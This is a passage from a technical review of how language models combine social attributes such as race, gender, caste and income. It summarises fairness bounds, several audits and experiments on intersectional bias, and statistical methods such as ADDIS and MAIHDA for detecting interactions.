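Correlation can also hide a real effect. Suppose retirement now raises the share of "man" guesses from 80% to 88% for manual jobs and from 30% to 44% for clerical ones. If 40% of retired people and 70% of working people have manual jobs, the overall shares are 62% for retired people and 65% for working people. The marginal odds ratio is 0.86, so a single-factor audit would suggest that retirement makes "man" slightly less likely, even though it makes "man" more likely in both occupations. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

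### What single-factor results can guarantee

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, investigated whether measurements of single attributes can at least bound the differences between combinations of attributes. For each outcome, they divide the highest probability for any combination by the lowest and take the logarithm. Joint unfairness is the largest of these values across all outcomes. Marginal unfairness is the same calculation for groups defined by a single attribute.

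They prove that, for a single outcome, the joint unfairness equals the sum of the marginal ones under two conditions. For a guess of "man", the facts must be independent among all the people in the data, and also among the people the model guesses are men. Bayes' rule then gives

P(man | retired, alone) = P(man) × [P(man | retired) / P(man)] × [P(man | alone) / P(man)]

Suppose half of the people are retired, half live alone, and the model guesses "man" for 40% of people overall. It guesses "man" for 48% of retired people and 32% of others, and for 50% of people who live alone and 30% of those who don't. If the two effects multiply, the rate is highest for retired people who live alone, at 0.4 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 60%, and lowest for people who are neither retired nor living alone, at 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 24%. The ratio between these rates is 2.5, the product of the two separate ratios, 1.5 and 1.67,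 so a single-factor audit would contain everything needed to calculate it.

To cover every outcome at once, the facts must also be independent among the people who receive each of the other guesses. Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that real data will almost never meet these conditions. For a yes-or-no guess, the conditions are so strict that the result is almost empty. The covariance of two facts equals their average covariance within each guess plus

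q(1 − q) × d₁ × d₂

where q is the share of "man" guesses and each d is the difference in how common a fact is between people guessed to be men and everyone else. If the facts are independent both overall and within each guess, this product must be zero, so at least one of the facts has no association with the guess. The sum then has at most one term that isn't zero. A seven-point scale is less restrictive because it has more possible answers.

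A single-factor audit can understate the effect even when the attributes are independent. Molina and Loiseau's appendix gives a milder version of the gerrymandering example, with two independent attributes. The outcome has a 75% probability if exactly one attribute applies and a 25% probability otherwise. Both marginal measures are zero, but the outcome is three times as likely in the most favoured cells as in the least favoured.

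For data that don't meet the conditions, Molina and Loiseau prove a weaker guarantee. Pick a guess at random, then pick two people who received it. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the log-ratio between their cells is no more than

sum of the marginal log-ratios + 2√2 × s* / √δ

As before, the sum uses the outcome that makes it largest. s* is zero when the facts meet the independence conditions and grows as they depart from them. To cover 90% of pairs, the auditor must add 8.9 times s*. If s* is 0.5, this multiplies the permitted ratio between cells by about 87, so the guarantee rules out very little.

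The sum without the extra term worked better as a rule of thumb. Molina and Loiseau trained a classifier to predict poverty using 1990 US census data on about 2.5 million people, and examined twelve sets of eight protected attributes. On average, the sum was reasonably close to the true joint unfairness, while the guaranteed limit was far above it. The sum is inaccurate when the cells follow no pattern. In simulated data with ten attributes and random probabilities, it was close to zero despite large differences between cells, because each single-attribute group was an average of 512 cells.

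Molina and Loiseau therefore suggest combining some attributes before adding up the results. An auditor with enough data could treat retirement and living alone as one attribute with four values, measure the largest log-ratio among those four groups, and add it to the results for the remaining attributes. At each step, their procedure merges the two attributes, or groups of attributes, whose merger gives the smallest s*. It stops when the data are too sparse for another merge. The sum then includes interactions within each merged group but can still miss those between groups.

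## How language models combine social facts in experiments

Researchers have run several experiments on how language models combine facts about a person. In each, they tell a model who a person is, such as a Black Republican or a low-income transgender woman, and measure an output, such as the opinions, job or symptoms the model attributes to that person. The models never guess gender from social facts in these experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about such guesses.

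In one large experiment, models given two traits mostly behaved as if they had received only one. But in two other experiments, the combined effect of different traits was close to the sum of their separate effects.

### Do models use both traits?

In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked eight models to predict how 1,000 Americans with a given profile would answer questions from 15 rounds of a Pew Research Center survey. Each profile specified one, two or three of seven traits: age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. The researchers compared the predictions with the real answers of every group that had at least 20 respondents.

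One question was about how much people worried about paying bills. Of all respondents, 34% worried a lot, 40% a little and 26% not at all. Among people earning $100,000 or more, the figures were 12%, 43% and 45%. A model that simulates high earners well should reproduce this difference.

To find out which traits a model had used, Rennard and Xypolopoulos looked at its errors, meaning the predicted share for each answer minus the real share. A model tends to get each group wrong in a characteristic way, so its errors work like a tracer. If it uses both traits, its error for the pair should look like the sum of the two separate errors. If it ignores one trait, the error should look like the error for the other trait alone. Here is an invented example, in percentage points:

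| Error in the model's prediction | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black respondents | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Republicans | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Sum of the two | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Black Republicans | +9 | −8 | −1 |

The error for Black Republicans is much more similar to the error for Black respondents than to the sum of the errors for Black respondents and Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers, ignores their size, and equals 1 when the lists are proportional. In the example, the similarity is 0.99 for Black respondents and 0.59 for the sum.

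The better of the two single traits beat the sum in 75.3% to 81.2% of comparisons, depending on the model. These figures are hard to interpret without a reference point, because the comparison favours single traits by testing two of them against one sum. When the two separate errors point in nearly the same direction, the winner depends largely on random variation.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore ran the same comparison on simulated pairs whose errors followed a known rule. They built these from GPT-4o-mini's real errors for single traits, plus noise measured by running one survey round four times. When they set the pair's error to the sum of the two single-trait errors plus noise, a single trait still fit better than the sum 40.3% of the time. When they set it to one trait's error plus noise, a single trait fit better 84.3% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's real figure was 78.4%, which is (78.4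 − 40.3)/(84.3 − 40.3), or 87%, of the way from pure addition to pure dominance by one trait. The same calculation, using each model's own noise, put the eight models between 83% and 95% of the way.

The conclusion held after a correction for errors that a model makes whoever it is simulating. These shared errors make its errors for different groups similar. Even the error for a random unrelated trait had a typical similarity of 0.84 to the pair's error, compared with 0.94 for the sum and 0.96 for the better single trait. The sum also counts the shared error twice. Rennard and Xypolopoulos corrected for this by subtracting the model's error for the average American once, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's position from 87% to 80% of the way to dominance. The range for all eight models was then 80% to 95%.

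Another comparison used the predictions themselves instead of their errors, measuring how far each profile moved GPT-4o-mini's answers from those it gave for the average American. The sum of the separate shifts performed best in 9.3% of these comparisons, while a perfectly additive model with the same noise would have done so in 29.7%.

Adding a third trait made little difference. The sum of all three was the best match in only 7.8% to 10.0% of cases, whereas perfect addition would give 67.2% and pure dominance 6.6%. A pair of traits was the best match in 52% to 66% of cases, and a single trait in roughly a third.

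Changing the instructions didn't help either. Telling GPT-4o-mini to consider both traits, or to reason step by step, changed its result by less than a point. For Claude Haiku 4.5, single traits won 79.7% of contests normally, 83.1% when it was told to combine the traits and 85.5% when it reasoned step by step. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were about as one-sided as the older ones, although the researchers tested them on only two survey rounds.

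The contest gives the same result whether a model ignores a trait or gives it a little weight. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated the weights, the dominant trait typically received 88% of the total.

### Which trait wins

The models kept the trait more strongly associated with real opinions in only 53% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% to 52% expected by chance, which weakens the case for using one trait as a shortcut. They kept gender 12.5 percentage points more often than the survey data justified, and race 9.5 points less often. GPT-4o-mini was particularly likely to discard minority identities such as Black, Hispanic or Jewish, and it kept "White" too often.

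The order of the traits in the prompt mattered little. When the researchers reversed the order, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the same trait in 88% of cases and Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, did so in 76%.

If models guessed gender in the same way, a single-factor audit would miss little of the combined effect. But it wouldn't show which fact the model keeps, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos' results suggest that this may not be the fact with the largest effect on its own.

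### Real groups come close to adding

The traits of real respondents combined almost additively. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran the contest on the real answers of groups with at least 100 people, the sum won 44.4% of the time. Even if the traits had combined perfectly additively, the sum would have won only 49.3% of the time, because small samples are noisy. Each trait typically had a weight of 0.95, where 1 means the trait kept its full separate effect.

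A simple additive formula also predicted the real answers well. For Black Republicans, for example, it adds the real shares of Black respondents and of Republicans who gave each answer, then subtracts the share of all respondents who did. On average, about 6% of a group would have had to change their answers to match this estimate, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini's own prediction. Applying the same formula to the model's single-trait predictions gave 25%. The model's predictions for pairs were therefore poor mainly because its predictions for single traits were wrong.

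Real groups also became more distinctive as they shared more traits. The squared distance between a group's answers and the whole population's averaged 0.0082 for one trait, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three, a 2.5-fold increase (about 1.6-fold in ordinary distance). The traits don't have to interact to produce this increase. If three traits each shift opinion by the same amount in unrelated directions, the squared distance is three times as large as for one trait, by Pythagoras's theorem.

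A group defined by several traits can be much more unusual than any group defined by just one of them, even though the effects of the traits only add together. These results cover Americans who answered multiple-choice questions between 2017 and 2021, and may not apply to health records or other countries.

### One more word in a test item

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called ComFair to test how language models combine social facts, and found that extra attributes can both cause and correct mistakes. They started with about 23,000 items and had GPT-5.2 insert words such as "older" or "Asian", producing 479,066 altered versions. For example, a story about a counsellor advising a man and a woman became one about an Asian man and an Asian woman. Experts reviewed a tenth of the items that passed an automatic check and approved 93.5% of that sample.

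Zhang and colleagues call an error "masked" when altering the item turns a wrong answer into a right one, because someone who saw only the altered item would not know that the model had failed the original. The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in recognising stereotypes in texts that mentioned gender. F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that counts both false alarms and missed cases.

| Word added | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Change in F1 |
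|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.6% | 14.8% | −0.118 |
| Black | 33.6% | 43.7% | +0.170 |

Adding "Black" improved the overall score, yet a third of the answers that had been right became wrong.

But random variation also produces changes in both directions, and Zhang and colleagues ran each item only once. Boufaied and colleagues asked six models the same questions repeatedly and found that some models answered less consistently than others. Without repeat runs, it is unclear how many of the changes in ComFair the added attribute caused.

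Zhang and colleagues checked whether any extra word would have the same effect. In a multiple-choice task, they inserted "White", "Black" or the neutral word "standing" in the same position. Across five models, F1 rose by an average of 0.025 for "White" and 0.102 for "Black", and fell by 0.008 for "standing". This suggests that the demographic words mattered, but nearly all of the rise came from three models. The control also doesn't match the main results. DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat gained 0.174 from "Black" in the control, but in the main results it started at 0.967 and lost 0.006. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the control must have used different items or scoring.

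The effect of an added word varied in open-ended writing too. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to continue prompts containing gender stereotypes, and had GPT-5.2 score the results for bias. Adding "White" made the continuations more biased in all ten models. Adding "Black" made them more biased in six models and less biased in four. People who scored a sample of the continuations agreed with GPT-5.2 about the direction of the change in 35 of 40 comparisons.

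These shifts changed the models' ranking from least to most biased. When the prompts included "Black", Gemini 3 Flash moved from fifth to third and Qwen3-235B from ninth to sixth. Some of the other changes in rank mean little because the models were almost tied. On the multiple-choice items about gender, for instance, eight of the ten models scored between 0.93 and 0.99.

ComFair has two versions of each item, one that mentions gender and one that mentions both gender and race. It can show whether mentioning race changes a model's answer when gender is already present, but not whether race would have the same effect alone. Testing whether the two effects add would also require a version with only race and a version with neither.

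### A large gap is not an interaction

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, report that disadvantages "compound non-additively" when models write explanations for students. They asked four models to explain maths and science problems to fictional Indian and American students, and estimated each explanation's reading level in US school grades. The gap between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grades. In one extreme case, a Qwen model explained the same circuit problem at grade 18.7 to a high-income student from an elite institute and at grade 8.4 to a disabled, low-income student from a rural area.

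Gupta and colleagues argue that the effects are not additive because the combined gaps are larger than those for any single trait. But additive effects can also meet this single-attribute criterion.

Some of their figures may reflect an interaction between income and college. High-income students at the elite Indian Institutes of Technology received explanations 1.15 grades more complex than those given to low-income students at state colleges. For GPT-4o-mini, which probably produced this result, the separate gap for income was 0.43 grades. The gap for college was about 0.35 grades, converted from the effect size the researchers report. The two gaps add up to about 0.8 grades, well below the 1.15 for the combination.

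But the excess could come from other differences between the students. The researchers used only 100 of the 5,184 possible Indian profiles, so each of the two groups probably had about ten members. If one group had more disabled students, that could easily explain the excess, because disability lowered the reading level by 0.5 to 1.1 grades. A proper test would also include low-income students at the elite institutes and high-income students at state colleges, and would balance the other traits.

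The size of the disability gap varied by caste, which is closer to evidence of interaction. The gap was 1.06 grades for students from Scheduled Tribes, 0.74 for the General category, 0.68 for Other Backward Classes and 0.54 for Scheduled Castes. Disadvantages didn't simply compound, since Scheduled Castes are a disadvantaged group but had the smallest gap. With so few profiles in each group, the variation could be due to chance or to differences in other traits.

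Gupta and colleagues found that the variance in reading levels rose from 3.77 to 5.31 as they added gender, income and caste to the profiles. The variance would also rise if the effects of these factors simply added together, because the variance of a sum of unrelated effects is the sum of their variances.

### Small interactions in job predictions

An older experiment did test for interaction directly. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, had the smallest version of GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, complete phrases such as "The Black woman works as a". They collected 396,000 completions, some of which used first names instead of descriptions. For the descriptions, they ran 262 regressions, one for each common job within each of four categories: ethnicity, religion, sexuality and politics. In simplified form, each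 regression was

log-odds of the job = a + b × woman + c × Black + d × (woman × Black)

The last term is the interaction.

Gender had a statistically significant effect in 59% to 71% of the regressions, depending on the category. Interactions were significant in about a third. Among the ethnic groups, the share ranged from 16% for "white woman" to 38% for "Hispanic woman". Chance alone would make about 5% of interactions significant, so many of them are probably real. But adding gender to the regressions raised the share of variation they explained by 3.3 percentage points on average, while adding the interactions raised it by only another 0.4. With 7,000 completions for each phrase, even a small interaction can be statistically significant.

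These averages could hide a few large interactions, because an interaction that strongly affected one job for one group would add little to an average over all jobs and groups.

This experiment has the closest mathematical link to gender guesses of any in this section. If a model's probabilities are consistent in both directions, an interaction in log-odds, like an odds ratio, is the same whichever variable the model predicts. For example, if "woman" and "Black" interact when GPT-2 predicts "nurse", then "nurse" and "Black" would interact by the same amount when it guesses gender. Real models aren't fully consistent, as Imran and colleagues' comparison with Bayes' rule showed, and GPT-2 is far weaker than current models. Still, the result is a reason to expect occupation and ethnicity to mostly add in log-odds when a model like GPT-2 guesses gender.

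### Simulated patients

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, tested more complete combinations of traits, including two social circumstances, income and relationship status. Four models filled in a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, for 120 types of simulated patient, covering every combination of five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses (single or married). Each model answered 30 times for each type with each of two prompt styles, giving 28,800 responses in total.

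Keough first predicted the average score for each type from the separate effects of the traits, which could differ between models. These effects explained about 95% of the variation after a penalty for the number of terms (adjusted R-squared = 0.947). Adding all six two-way interactions raised adjusted R-squared to 0.958. The improvement was statistically significant, as were three of the six interactions individually, but the separate effects explained much more of the variation.

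An interaction that explains little of the overall variation can still matter for a particular group. At high incomes, cisgender men scored 0.46 points above the additive prediction and transgender women scored 0.39 below it. At middle incomes, cisgender patients scored about 0.29 below the prediction and transgender patients about 0.29 above it. The gap between transgender women and cisgender men was therefore about 1.4 points wider at middle incomes than at high incomes, which is substantial given an average gap of about 3.6 points.

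Keough found no correlation between the number of marked traits a patient had and how far the score departed from the additive prediction. This doesn't fit a pattern of compounding disadvantage, in which each additional disadvantage would make the others worse and push scores further above the prediction.

The evidence for interaction also depends on how the analyst treats differences between models. All four models gave higher scores to transgender patients, for example, but the increase ranged from 0.8 points for GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. When Keough assumed that each trait had the same effect in every model, these differences counted as unexplained noise. The F statistic, which compares the variation explained by the interactions with the variation left over, then fell from 4.24 to 0.60. Leaving out one model, GLM-4.7, also lowered it from 4.24 to 1.70, so the interactions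 were not equally strong in all four.

### What each design can detect

| Study | Combinations tested | Can it test addition? | Can it detect dominance by one fact? | Can it measure interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennard and Xypolopoulos | Single traits, pairs and threes | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Zhang and colleagues | One attribute, then the same item with more | No | No | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Gender with and without one other trait | Yes, in log-odds | Indirectly | Yes, in log-odds |
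| Gupta and colleagues | 100 of about 5,000 profiles per country | Only roughly | No | Only roughly |
| Keough | All 120 combinations | Yes, in points | Indirectly | Yes, in points |

Rennard and Xypolopoulos compare only two kinds of explanation for a model's behavior, the sum of the traits' effects and the best single trait. If a model treated Black Republicans in a way that resembled neither, their method would still assign the case to whichever explanation was closer. The audit of Indian personas by Rahul and colleagues, which the next section covers, instead measures how far each pair of traits departs from an additive baseline.

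Regressions like those of Kirk and colleagues and Keough can detect dominance because it is a form of interaction. Suppose low income raises a simulated patient's score by 5 points and being transgender raises it by 3. For a patient with both traits, a model that adds the two effects would raise the score by 8, but one that used only the larger effect would raise it by 5, an interaction of −3 points. In Keough's experiment, no gender group's average at low incomes was more than 0.18 points from the additive prediction, so the models must have used both income and gender identity.

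This is hard to reconcile with Rennard and Xypolopoulos' finding that one trait usually dominates. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies included GPT-4o-mini. The evidence for interaction in Keough's analysis was stronger without GPT-4o-mini, so that model was probably closer to additive than the others.

Differences between the tasks may explain more. Keough measured an average score on one scale, and both low income and being transgender raised it considerably. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured the direction of change across several possible answers, for questions where most traits shift real opinion only slightly. A model might add two strong associations that point the same way but fail to account for a weak one. In the French hospital records, some occupations had large effects on the models' gender guesses, and many other facts had small ones.

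## How to test whether two factors interact

To test whether two factors interact, an auditor needs to predict what their combined effect would be if their separate effects simply added. Many audits of language models instead use the single-attribute criterion, under which a combination counts as intersectional if it fares worse than each of its parts alone. This criterion can flag factors that only add and miss factors that interact strongly.

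### Three points, four points and five

Rahul and colleagues illustrate the problem using a model that rates people's anxiety and depression. It rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression than a Hindu man. If the two effects only add, the model rates a Muslim woman higher by both amounts, which puts her √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the Hindu man. This is farther than 3 or 4, so the criterion flags Muslim women even though the two factors don't interact.

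If there is also a real interaction of 1.5 points, its effect on the distance depends on its direction. If it points the same way as the combined shift, the distance grows to 6.5. If it is at a right angle to that shift, the distance is 5.2, which is hard to distinguish from the distance with no interaction. If it points back towards the Hindu man, the distance falls to 3.5, and the criterion no longer flags Muslim women.

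Rahul and colleagues prove exactly when two purely additive effects meet the criterion. Call the longer shift u and the shorter one v. The combined distance is greater than the length of u whenever

cos(angle between u and v) > −(length of v) / (2 × length of u)

This means any angle below 120° for shifts of equal length, and any angle below about 112° for shifts of 3 and 4 points. Shifts at a right angle, as in the example, always qualify.

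A gender prediction is a single probability, so two facts shift it either in the same direction or in opposite directions. The criterion therefore flags every additive pair that shifts it in the same direction and no additive pair that shifts it in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the probability of "man" is 40% with neither fact, 50% given only that the person has retired, and 55% given only that they live alone. The larger separate shift is 15 points, so the criterion flags the combination if the probability given both facts is more than 15 points from 40%.

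| Probability of "man" with both facts | Interaction | Distance from 40% | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | +10 points | 35 points | Yes |
| 65% | 0 | 25 points | Yes |
| 60% | −5 points | 20 points | Yes |
| 30% | −35 points | 10 points | No |

The only case that the criterion misses is the one with by far the largest interaction.

Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Rahul and colleagues take this as a reason to compare a combination with the sum of its parts. The single-attribute criterion compares the combination only with the larger part.

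### Shuffled identities

An auditor also has to rule out chance. The usual way is to build datasets in which the effect is absent, called a null, and count how often they produce a result as large as the real one. According to Rahul and colleagues, audits that test their claims about combinations generally use a null in which identity has no effect at all. One way to build it is to shuffle identities, so each fictional person keeps their answers but receives someone else's gender, caste and so on.

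Shuffling removes the separate effects of gender and caste as well as their interaction, so combinations in the shuffled data sit close to the average. In the real data, two biases that simply add together can move a combination far from the average, and the result looks significant. This shows that identity affects the predictions, but not that gender and caste interact.

A suitable null keeps each attribute's separate effect and removes only the interaction. Rahul and colleagues adapted one from the statisticians Freedman and Lane for their method, ADDIS (Additive Intersectional Screen).

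### How ADDIS works

Rahul and colleagues gave language models their 10,000 Indian personas, each described in one of 50 everyday scenes, such as a queue at a public office. The models rated every persona on 82 questionnaire items, such as whether "this person is the life of the party". ADDIS can use the separate answers or nine scores calculated from them: five personality traits, enjoyment of thinking, empathy, anxiety and depression. It has five steps:

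1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the answers from all six attributes. Each value, such as "Hindu" or "Christian", gets its own coefficient, and there are no interaction terms.
2. For each persona, subtract the predicted answers from the actual ones. Average these leftovers, or residuals, over everyone in a cell. The length of the resulting list of numbers is the cell's distance from its additive prediction.
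3. Build 2,000 null datasets by keeping every prediction, flipping the sign of each persona's residuals at random and adding the two back together. Repeat the first two steps on each dataset.
4. Standardise each cell's distance using its average and spread across the null datasets, because small cells vary more by chance.
5. Record the largest standardised distance in each null dataset. Flag a real cell only if its own standardised distance exceeds 95% of these maxima.

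The regression includes all six attributes even though only two define each cell. If a cell of older women contained many poor personas, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction between age and gender in a regression on those two attributes alone.

The third step works because an interaction shifts the ratings of all personas in a cell in the same direction. Suppose it puts the anxiety ratings of 100 personas 1 point above the regression's predictions. After the random flips, about half the ratings are 1 point above the predictions and half are 1 point below, so the average difference is close to zero. The flips don't remove the factors' separate effects because those are part of the predictions.

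The last step corrects for the number of tests. An auditor who tested each of the 738 cells at the usual 5% level would expect about 37 false flags. ADDIS is instead designed to keep the chance of even one false flag at 5%.

ADDIS distances are smaller than the interactions calculated earlier from differences of differences, because ADDIS measures from the average persona. If two yes-or-no facts are unrelated and each applies to half of the people, the distance is a quarter of the difference of differences. In the case above where the probability with both facts is 75%, the interaction is 10 points, but ADDIS would predict 72.5% for people with both facts and report a distance of 2.5 points.

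### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows in advance which facts interact in a real model, so Rahul and colleagues also built test data where they knew the answer. They took real answers from three models, kept the separate effect of every attribute and removed the interactions, so any interaction a method flagged in these 150 datasets was a false positive. They then added interactions of a known size and counted how many each method found. The table shows the results for the nine scores before rounding.

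| Measure | Null | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute criterion | Shuffled identities | 66.1 | 48% |
| Single-attribute criterion | Separate effects kept | 0.03 | 32% |
| ADDIS | Separate effects kept | 0.09 | 84% |

The difference between 66.1 and 0.09 false flags comes from the choice of null. With the better null, the single-attribute criterion raises fewer false flags than ADDIS. But it misses two-thirds of the planted interactions, because it measures distance from the average persona rather than from the additive prediction.

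How well the repaired criterion works depends on the direction of the interaction. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of 0.4 standard deviations along a cell's combined shift, the criterion detected 43% of them and ADDIS detected 38%. When they planted interactions of the same size at a right angle to the shift, the criterion detected none and ADDIS detected 53%. With nine scores, most directions are close to a right angle to the shift, so the criterion will usually do badly. A gender guess has only one dimension, so it avoids this problem, but the criterion would still miss interactions between facts that push the guess in opposite directions.

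The 84% figure makes ADDIS look somewhat better than it is, because Rahul and colleagues planted the interactions in cells that ADDIS had already flagged in real answers. They acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison. In a broader test with interactions in five randomly chosen cells, ADDIS found 95% of those the same size as before (one standard deviation), 52% of those half as large, and only 2% of those a fifth as large, so it can easily miss small interactions.

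ADDIS was less reliable on answers rounded to whole numbers, as real questionnaire answers are. It raised a false flag in 20% of rounded datasets, four times the intended rate. This figure excludes cells where rounding alone creates an interaction large enough to detect. Including them, as the wording of the researchers' preregistered plan required, raises it to 40%. When the researchers kept the rounded noise but made the averages exactly additive, the rate returned to about 5%. The extra flags were therefore real interactions on the answer scale, but they came from rounding, not from how the model treats a combination of identities.

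### MAIHDA and other methods

Public health researchers have their own method for studying combinations, called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on simulated blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people. The tutorial divides them by sex, race, education, income and age into 384 groups, which correspond to cells.

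The analyst fits two models. The first leaves out the effects of the separate factors and estimates how much the averages vary between cells. In the example, this variance is 9.33. The second model includes the separate effects of the five factors, and the remaining variance between cells is 0.80. Adding the separate effects together therefore explains (9.33 − 0.80)/9.33, or 91%, of the variance between cells, and interactions account for the other 9%.

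MAIHDA also estimates an interaction for every cell, but it shrinks each estimate towards zero according to how little data the cell contains. The share that it keeps is

variance between cells / (variance between cells + variance between individuals / number of people in the cell)

In the example, the variance between individuals is about 90. If a cell's average is 5 points above its additive prediction, MAIHDA keeps 8% of the gap (0.4 points) when the cell has 10 people, and 47% (2.3 points) when it has 100. This makes an analyst less likely to mistake chance variation in a small cell for an interaction, but more likely to miss a real one.

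The 91% is a summary, and Evans and colleagues warn that a single cell can still have a large interaction. They also argue that finding no interaction does not disprove intersectionality, because the theory concerns people's experiences under overlapping systems of oppression, and those experiences may or may not produce a statistical interaction in a particular outcome.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model guesses "man", MAIHDA measures interactions in log-odds. The analyst can convert a cell's interaction to percentage points by calculating the cell's probability with and without the interaction and taking the difference.

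Some researchers hoped that shrinkage would also solve the problem of testing many combinations at once. *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* (Bell, Holman and Jones, 2019) cautions that this depends on assumptions that are likely to be false. The benchmark by Rahul and colleagues supports this caution. The table shows results on rounded answers, with planted interactions of two standard deviations.

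| Method | What it tests | Datasets with a false flag | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDIS | Each cell's distance from its additive prediction | 20% | 78% | 72% |
| Regression for each question | An interaction term for one question at a time | 99% | 59% | 20% |
| MAIHDA | Each cell's shrunken interaction | 97% | 76% | 28% |
| PERMANOVA | All combinations of two attributes at once | 73% | 73% | 2% |

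MAIHDA detected almost as many interactions as ADDIS but flagged a false one in nearly every dataset. Rahul and colleagues ran it on only 30 datasets because it is slow. It may still be good for estimating the average outcome in each cell, which is a different task from deciding which cells interact. In *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, Mahendran and colleagues (2022) found MAIHDA the most accurate of several methods for estimating yes-or-no outcomes, especially in small samples.

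A separate regression for each question, similar to Kirk and colleagues' method for jobs, did much better on unrounded answers. With standard errors that allow the noise to differ between cells, it raised about as few false alarms as ADDIS. It also detected 97% of interactions confined to one question, against 53% for ADDIS, which dilutes such effects by measuring distance across all the questions. But only about half of the regression's flags in that test were correct. An audit of gender guesses has only one outcome, so combining many answers is no longer an advantage, and a regression with interaction terms would be a natural choice.

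PERMANOVA tests whether two attributes interact but can't identify the cell responsible. This limitation largely explains its 2% result. Rahul and colleagues also tried HInter, a method that reports a problem when changing two identity words changes the answer but changing either word alone does not. It flagged every pair of changes in every model, including a control pair they expected to show little interaction.

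### What ADDIS found in 13 models

Rahul and colleagues then used ADDIS on the real answers of 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters. On the nine scores, it flagged an average of 22 of the 738 cells, or 3.0%. On the separate answers, which carry more information, it flagged 55, or 7.5%.

The single-attribute criterion with shuffled identities flagged 52 cells per model on the nine scores, but only about nine of these were among the 22. Without a significance test, combinations were farther from the average than both of their parts in 75% to 83% of cells. The figure was also about 75% in the synthetic data without interactions, so an auditor could learn almost nothing from it.

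In every model, gender identity and sexual orientation interacted more than any other pair of attributes on the nine scores. Their 12 combinations made up less than 2% of the cells but a third of the flags. ADDIS flagged both queer and heterosexual transgender people in all 13 models. The single-attribute criterion missed heterosexual transgender people in 12 of them.

Models rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted and less anxious than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. The differences on any one scale were small. In a typical model, the anxiety rating was 0.28 points below the prediction on a scale from 0 to 21. ADDIS flagged the combination because small differences across nine scores added up to a large distance.

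One unusual cell distorts the estimated effects of its row and column, which can make other cells in that row or column look unusual too, so these flags are not independent findings. For example, ADDIS flagged queer men in 12 models, but in only four of them after Rahul and colleagues added a separate term for queer transgender people.

When the researchers tested five of the models on 5,000 new personas, only about half of the flagged cells reappeared, although those for transgender people did. The direction of the effects depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the original wording, 10 of 13 models rated queer transgender personas as less anxious than predicted, but with two new wordings, only 5 of 12 and 1 of 12 did. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that gender identity and sexual orientation interact in these models, but not about whether the combination raises or lowers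 the anxiety rating.

A flag may also arise simply because the model reacts to a contradictory persona, such as a man described as lesbian, which the random design sometimes produced. A flagged pair can reflect an interaction among three attributes, because ADDIS tests only two at a time. An interaction isn't necessarily harmful, since a lower anxiety rating could hurt someone who needs treatment but help someone applying for a job.

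### Changing two labels

ADDIS found little interaction involving caste. No combination that included a caste was significant in more than four of the 13 models. But the dataset had 31 caste and community labels and six social classes, so each combination of caste and class had only about 54 personas, compared with about 830 for each combination of gender identity and sexual orientation. Random variation in the average for a combination of caste and class was therefore about four times as large. ADDIS excluded 47 of these caste and class combinations because they had fewer than 50 personas.

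Rahul and colleagues avoided this problem by writing four versions of the same persona: a rich Brahmin, a rich Dalit, a poor working-class Brahmin and a poor working-class Dalit. (Brahmins are traditionally at the top of the caste hierarchy, and Dalits are outside and below it.) Everything else, including the scene, stayed the same. The interaction is the effect of changing caste for the poor persona minus its effect for the rich one, averaged over many personas. This comparison cancels out differences in age, religion and setting, which would otherwise add noise.

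They did the same for three other pairs of labels. One pair was a control that changed age and class by a single step each. The sizes below combine all the questions, so they are useful only for comparing the rows.

| Labels changed | Typical size of interaction | Models in which it exceeded the control |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
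| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class (control) | 0.47 | – |

The interaction between caste and class was almost as large as the one between gender identity and sexual orientation, which ADDIS had found in every model. Models typically rated a poor working-class Dalit as more conscientious and less extraverted than the separate effects of the two labels would suggest. ADDIS therefore didn't flag caste because it had too little data, and the same could be true of other small cells it didn't flag.

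Changing the labels also shows that the labels cause the interaction, at least within these prompts. It doesn't show how models treat real Indians, whose caste, class and religion are correlated. The experiment also measures how models treat people, so it is only indirect evidence about how they guess gender.

### Do intersectional fairness metrics measure interaction?

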